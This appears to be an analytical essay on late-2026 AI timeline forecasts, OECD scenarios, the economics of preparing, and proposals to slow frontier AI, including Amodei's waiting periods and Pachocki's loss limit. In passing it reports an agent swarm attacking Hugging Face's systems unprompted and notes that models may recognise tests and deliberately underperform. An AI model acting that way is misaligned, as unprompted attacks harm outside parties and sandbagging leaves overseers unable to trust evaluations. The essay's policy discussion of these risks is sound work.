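Forecasts moved earlier again in April 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecast when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He now thought METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5, and that an AI would need to handle one-year tasks instead of three-year tasks. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo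 and Halstead, 2026) reported hardly any change.

Three months later the group changed its mind sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone for research than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

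The forecasters were reacting mainly to METR's study of Anthropic, from which they calculate that AI makes the company's progress 1.7 times as fast. They tried several ways of estimating a date from recent data, but nobody had learned anything new about whether science ends.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
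| Extend employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that comes with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only simulated futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods rely heavily on the same few months at one company. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks METR's redacted report "is missing too much". Also, in August even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up as large as the one in the last row by November. The model's forecast was badly off, and the February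 date therefore comes from the few simulated futures to which it had assigned a very low probability. Lifland and colleagues investigated what had gone wrong with the model but reached no firm conclusion.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the group was right to shorten its dates, but he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, even without a deliberate slowdown. All these people expect progress to continue but disagree about what will happen next year.

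### Where two forecasts part

On 10 November, the day Lifland and colleagues published their new dates, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a new institute with a very different outlook. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they also expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative. But they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit AI's effects on society more than its capabilities will. Two of them had already compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

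In medicine, for example, some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and others reply that clinical trials take years however fast AI finds new drugs. Kapoor and colleagues accept this reply but think it should start a discussion about how to test drugs faster.

The two groups disagree partly because they are forecasting different things. An AI company could replace its researchers with AI in 2027 while hospitals were still deciding which software to buy in 2032. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that when diagnostic AI matches doctors in research settings, hospitals often take another three to five years to adopt it widely.

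The two groups disagree mainly about whether success at tasks with checkable answers carries over to open-ended work. Lifland and colleagues think AI's judgement about which research to pursue is improving fast enough to surpass people's soon. Kapoor and colleagues see "a growing chasm" between the two kinds of task. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. If that gap persists, people will have to keep directing the research, which limits how much AI can speed it up.

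Some evidence points the other way. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of ordinary coding agents a topic, access to papers and an instruction to make useful progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had written research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, though a full review would take them months. So agents can probably do a good deal of routine theory without being told which ideas to try. It is harder to say whether they can judge which results matter, because nobody has read most of the results.

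Their experience also suggests that a bottleneck can form within research, well before hospitals or regulators get involved. In a survey they cite of 637 American and British scientists, 46 percent of those who save time by using AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

We can't choose between these forecasts by asking whether science has a natural stopping point. Repeating the open-ended tests with each new generation of models, as Kapoor and colleagues plan to do, would give better evidence.

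### Four scenarios for 2030

Governments often plan with scenarios instead of dates. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (February 2026) describe four scenarios in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Bengio and colleagues adopted these scenarios in the safety report. They call all four plausible and find little agreement among experts about which is most likely.

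| Scenario | AI in 2030 | What would have to happen after 2025 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with much human help | Current methods hit fundamental limits because returns diminish, compute or investment falls short, or no major new algorithms appear | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant that can handle longer tasks but can't learn new skills well | Reasoning training generalises less well than hoped, investors see lower returns, and shortages slow the growth of compute and data | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
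| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that can do many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Compute and data keep growing, and researchers overcome present weaknesses such as poor learning on the job | Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive work and sets its own plans for broad goals | Major new algorithms appear and AI contributes more and more to its own development | DNA sequencing, 2000–2020 |

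The first scenario is already out of date as written, because gains continued after 2025. The length of tasks that the best models complete half the time has grown from about three hours to about a work week. Progress could still stall next year, but AI would then be well above the level the scenario describes.

In software, models already do more than the useful assistant that the second scenario describes for 2030. But the scenario's condition about investors looks more likely to be met than it did in February, now that AI shares have fallen and borrowing costs have risen. Its condition about reasoning training also remains open, since Kapoor and colleagues disagree with the AI Futures Project on much the same question.

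Progress has so far beaten the forecasts that accompanied the third scenario. Bengio and colleagues extended the trend at an 80 percent success rate and projected that AI would do software tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. By Naam's figures, Claude Mythos Preview could already do four-hour tasks at that rate in early 2026. Experts surveyed for their report gave even odds that AI would reach 75 percent by 2030 on FrontierMath's undergraduate-level problems, and GPT-6 Astra has already scored well above that on the hardest tier. At a 50 percent success rate, which few employers would accept, AI still can't do month-long tasks, but these are only about two doublings beyond a work week, or seven months at the recent pace.

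The fourth scenario depends partly on AI contributing more to its own development, which now seems to be happening, at least at Anthropic. The safety report cites a pilot survey on whether AI might soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years to 2024. The median probability was 20 percent among AI forecasting experts and 8 percent among generalists with good forecasting records. METR's estimate is a twofold speed-up rather than a threefold one, but its comparison period is later, when AI was probably already improving faster. The scenario also includes robots that can work in many industries, which faster AI research doesn't guarantee.

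The British government's *AI Scenarios 2030* groups its five scenarios by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off, with no separate heading for a stall. Omitting that heading may be reasonable for 2030, but the claim that science is endless wouldn't justify it, since the stall the OECD describes could come from a shortage of money, compute or ideas.

### Whether preparing is cheap

People who can't tell whether AI will keep improving or level off sometimes argue that they should prepare for continued progress, even if they doubt it will happen. They reason that this would waste only a little effort if AI levels off, whereas preparing for a plateau may leave them unprepared for a disaster if AI keeps improving.

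*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), which considers whether AI systems might have interests that matter morally, recommends planning for every realistic possibility, including rapid progress. It adds that its advice would stand even if progress slowed, because existing systems already have some of the relevant features. Such preparation is easy to defend because it is useful whether progress is rapid or slow.

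In general, preparing is worthwhile if:

*p* × *e* × *H* > *c*

Here *p* is the probability that progress continues, *H* is the harm it would do to people who hadn't prepared, *e* is the share of that harm that preparation would prevent, and *c* is what preparation costs. The table gives the lowest *p* that would justify preparing.

| Harm compared with the cost of preparing | Preparation prevents all of it | Prevents half | Prevents a tenth |
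|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 1 percent | 2 percent | 10 percent |
| 20 times | 5 percent | 10 percent | 50 percent |
| 5 times | 20 percent | 40 percent | Never worthwhile |

The argument works well in the top left of the table, where it doesn't depend on science being endless or even on progress being likely next year. It gets much weaker as preparation becomes less effective. People preparing for a technology that doesn't exist yet often don't know what will help, so *e* could easily be small.

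Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warns that premature regulation could be ill-conceived and obstruct progress. Bengio and colleagues similarly fear that governments that act too early will entrench measures that don't work. Passing a poor rule can then use up the political effort needed for a better one.

Preparing for continued progress can also do considerable harm. AI companies are preparing by borrowing to build data centres, and a plateau would ruin some of them. If preparation means slowing AI down, patients may wait longer for cures. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wants a slower pace, writes that his father died only a few years before researchers found a cure for his disease.

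Karnofsky proposes making preparations that are easy to revise. He compares companies' early safety commitments to the rough first version of a product, which its makers release and then improve. Many are if-then commitments, in which a company promises certain protections only if its models reach a certain ability. Most of the burden then arises only if progress continues. Gusev and Bernal Neira want universities to plan similarly by deciding now what they will do if, for example, AI reviewers become as reliable as human experts. They argue that institutions take years to change while models change within months, so a policy designed for today's models will take effect after newer models have replaced them.

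Mowshowitz adds that a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, or if it has no fallback in case 2027 passes without one. A government would fail this test if it ordered a five-year study, which might finish too late, or if it spent its whole AI safety budget in one year, which would leave nothing for later years.

### Proposals to slow down

If the subject, money and ideas never run out, progress will end only if people choose to stop it. Forecasts usually leave that possibility aside. Lifland and colleagues, for example, assume no substantial deliberate slowdown in forecasting their 2027 milestone. If the milestone has a 60 percent chance of being reached by 2027 under that assumption, and there is a 25 percent chance of a slowdown that delays it past 2027, its overall chance of being reached by 2027 is 45 percent.

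A slowdown has become more likely since September, when Amodei (2026) called for one in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, which he compares to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now supports a slowdown because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling them to. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, about 700 agents took part.

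Amodei's plan has three steps. First, AI companies would let independent evaluators work inside them with nearly the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, governments would try to reach an agreement that includes China. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he wants companies to use the extra time to run their operations more carefully, improve alignment (making models behave as intended), study what happens inside models, and test them better.

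On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed five principles for a law. Companies would have to assess risks before training or using a new leading model, submit to outside testing, and let the evaluators in. They would also have to wait before using a much more capable model to build its successor. Regulators could block models that passed certain levels of ability without matching safety measures. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the wait would start at 60 to 90 days, with an exception for safety work, and that Amodei doesn't specify the levels of ability.

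Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model from November to January, though smaller research projects continue, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new leading model to improve future ones.

A waiting period sets a minimum length for each round of self-improvement. The table shows the most rounds that would fit into a year if the wait were the only delay, and the total gain if each round made the system 50 percent better.

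| Waiting period | Most rounds in a year | Total improvement in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | About 38,000-fold |
| 60 days | 6 | 11-fold |
| 90 days | 4 | 5-fold |

Training also takes time, so a real company would manage far fewer than 26 rounds. It could offset part of the wait by making each round bigger or by letting the previous model keep working. Still, a 90-day wait would constrain a fast loop, while a 14-day wait hardly would.

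The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) makes the same complaint more bluntly in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He compares the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the 14-day offer is like slowing to 85. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that the most dangerous systems are six generations away. The offer would then gain 12 weeks in total, while the proposed legal minimum would gain 12 to 18 months, much closer to the extra year or two that Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk.

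Mowshowitz supports much of the plan but doubts it would constrain companies, because a company could write a risk report that satisfied the rules and revealed little. He notes that Anthropic already has one safety framework for a California law and another for its own use. He also asks why Amodei believes companies can build such systems safely at all. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Greg Casar, a member of Congress who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control".

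Governments have been harder to persuade than rival companies. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that after the September essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman said he agreed about the pace. But President Trump refused a slowdown and China dismissed the plan as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The White House has since moved a little, and by early October it had got the big companies to sign an accord that lets them meet to agree on safety standards.

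#### A limit on loss

Jakub Pachocki's proposal, which OpenAI published in November, bases the limit on prediction error, or loss, rather than on abilities or waiting time. Companies would agree not to train a model below a certain loss until they had reached a specific goal in understanding and monitoring AI. One such goal would be to find a replacement for today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning to check what it is doing.

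He prefers loss as a measure because it tracks pretraining progress whether people or machines make it. He fears that AI could produce a great many pretraining discoveries as early as 2027, much as it did with mathematical proofs in 2026. A limit would have to come soon to make a difference. At the 2026 rate, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about ten weeks, and he expects the next new abilities to appear at 0.70.

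If loss is used to set a limit, its weaknesses as a measure become loopholes. Any limit that allowed GPT-4o would also have allowed the much more capable o3, and Kaplan warns that a company could inflate its measured loss on purpose.

Amodei's capability thresholds would catch gains from later training, but they depend on tests that a model might recognise and deliberately fail. Pachocki expects models to get better at noticing when someone is testing them. Measuring loss during pretraining gives a model less opportunity to hide its ability, so regulators might do best to require both measurements.

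### Unending and unstoppable

Even if science has no natural stopping point, the people who study it can stop, as history shows. Someone who is counting can stop at twelve even though there is no largest whole number. People often answer such proposals by saying that nobody can stop science, but this doesn't follow from the lack of a natural stopping point.

In July 1974, a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to hold off on certain experiments that moved genes between organisms, because nobody knew whether the results would be dangerous. Researchers complied, even though genetic engineering still had almost all of its discoveries ahead of it. The following February, about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules under which most of the work could resume.

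That pause lasted only months, but others have lasted decades. Scottish researchers cloned a sheep in 1996, and Chinese researchers announced cloned monkeys in 2018, so biologists are probably close to being able to clone a person. Many countries forbid it, and nobody has given credible evidence of a cloned baby.

Soviet genetics shows that when one country stops research, others can continue it. From 1948 until the mid-1960s, the Soviet government suppressed the field in favour of Trofim Lysenko's theories. Meanwhile, researchers elsewhere discovered the structure of DNA and worked out most of the genetic code. Amodei's main objection to a pause in AI development is similar, since he fears that authoritarian states would carry on.

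AI is harder to stop than the technologies in these cases, partly because far more money is at stake. Nobody stood to earn hundreds of billions of dollars from cloned babies. Companies have still shown that they can hold back a product, though that falls far short of stopping a field. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #188* that OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra in September because of alignment failures. But OpenAI released a cheaper model in its place, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed within two months.

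Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that no single company or institution can control how fast AI changes research, because anyone with access to current models can run them. This is convincing for the use of existing models but less so for building stronger ones, which takes huge numbers of chips that one Taiwanese company makes with machines from one Dutch company. Few fields have ever depended on so few suppliers, and governments that agreed on a limit could use them to enforce it.

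Such a limit would get harder to enforce each year. By Genewein and colleagues' figures, better chips and algorithms multiply the effective compute developers get for the same money by 4.5 every year. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $540,000 in five years, which thousands of organisations could afford. If a ban ended all work on algorithms, better chips alone would still cut the cost to about $130 million. A pause of a year or two is therefore far more practical than a permanent ban, which would have to cover smaller and smaller projects or restrict progress in chips as well.

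The belief that nobody can stop AI can also be partly self-fulfilling, since a company that expects its rivals to continue has a reason to continue too. Mowshowitz asks Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. A company head who said yes would be objecting to a pause only because others won't stop, while one who said no would have to argue that a pause is a bad idea even if everyone joined.
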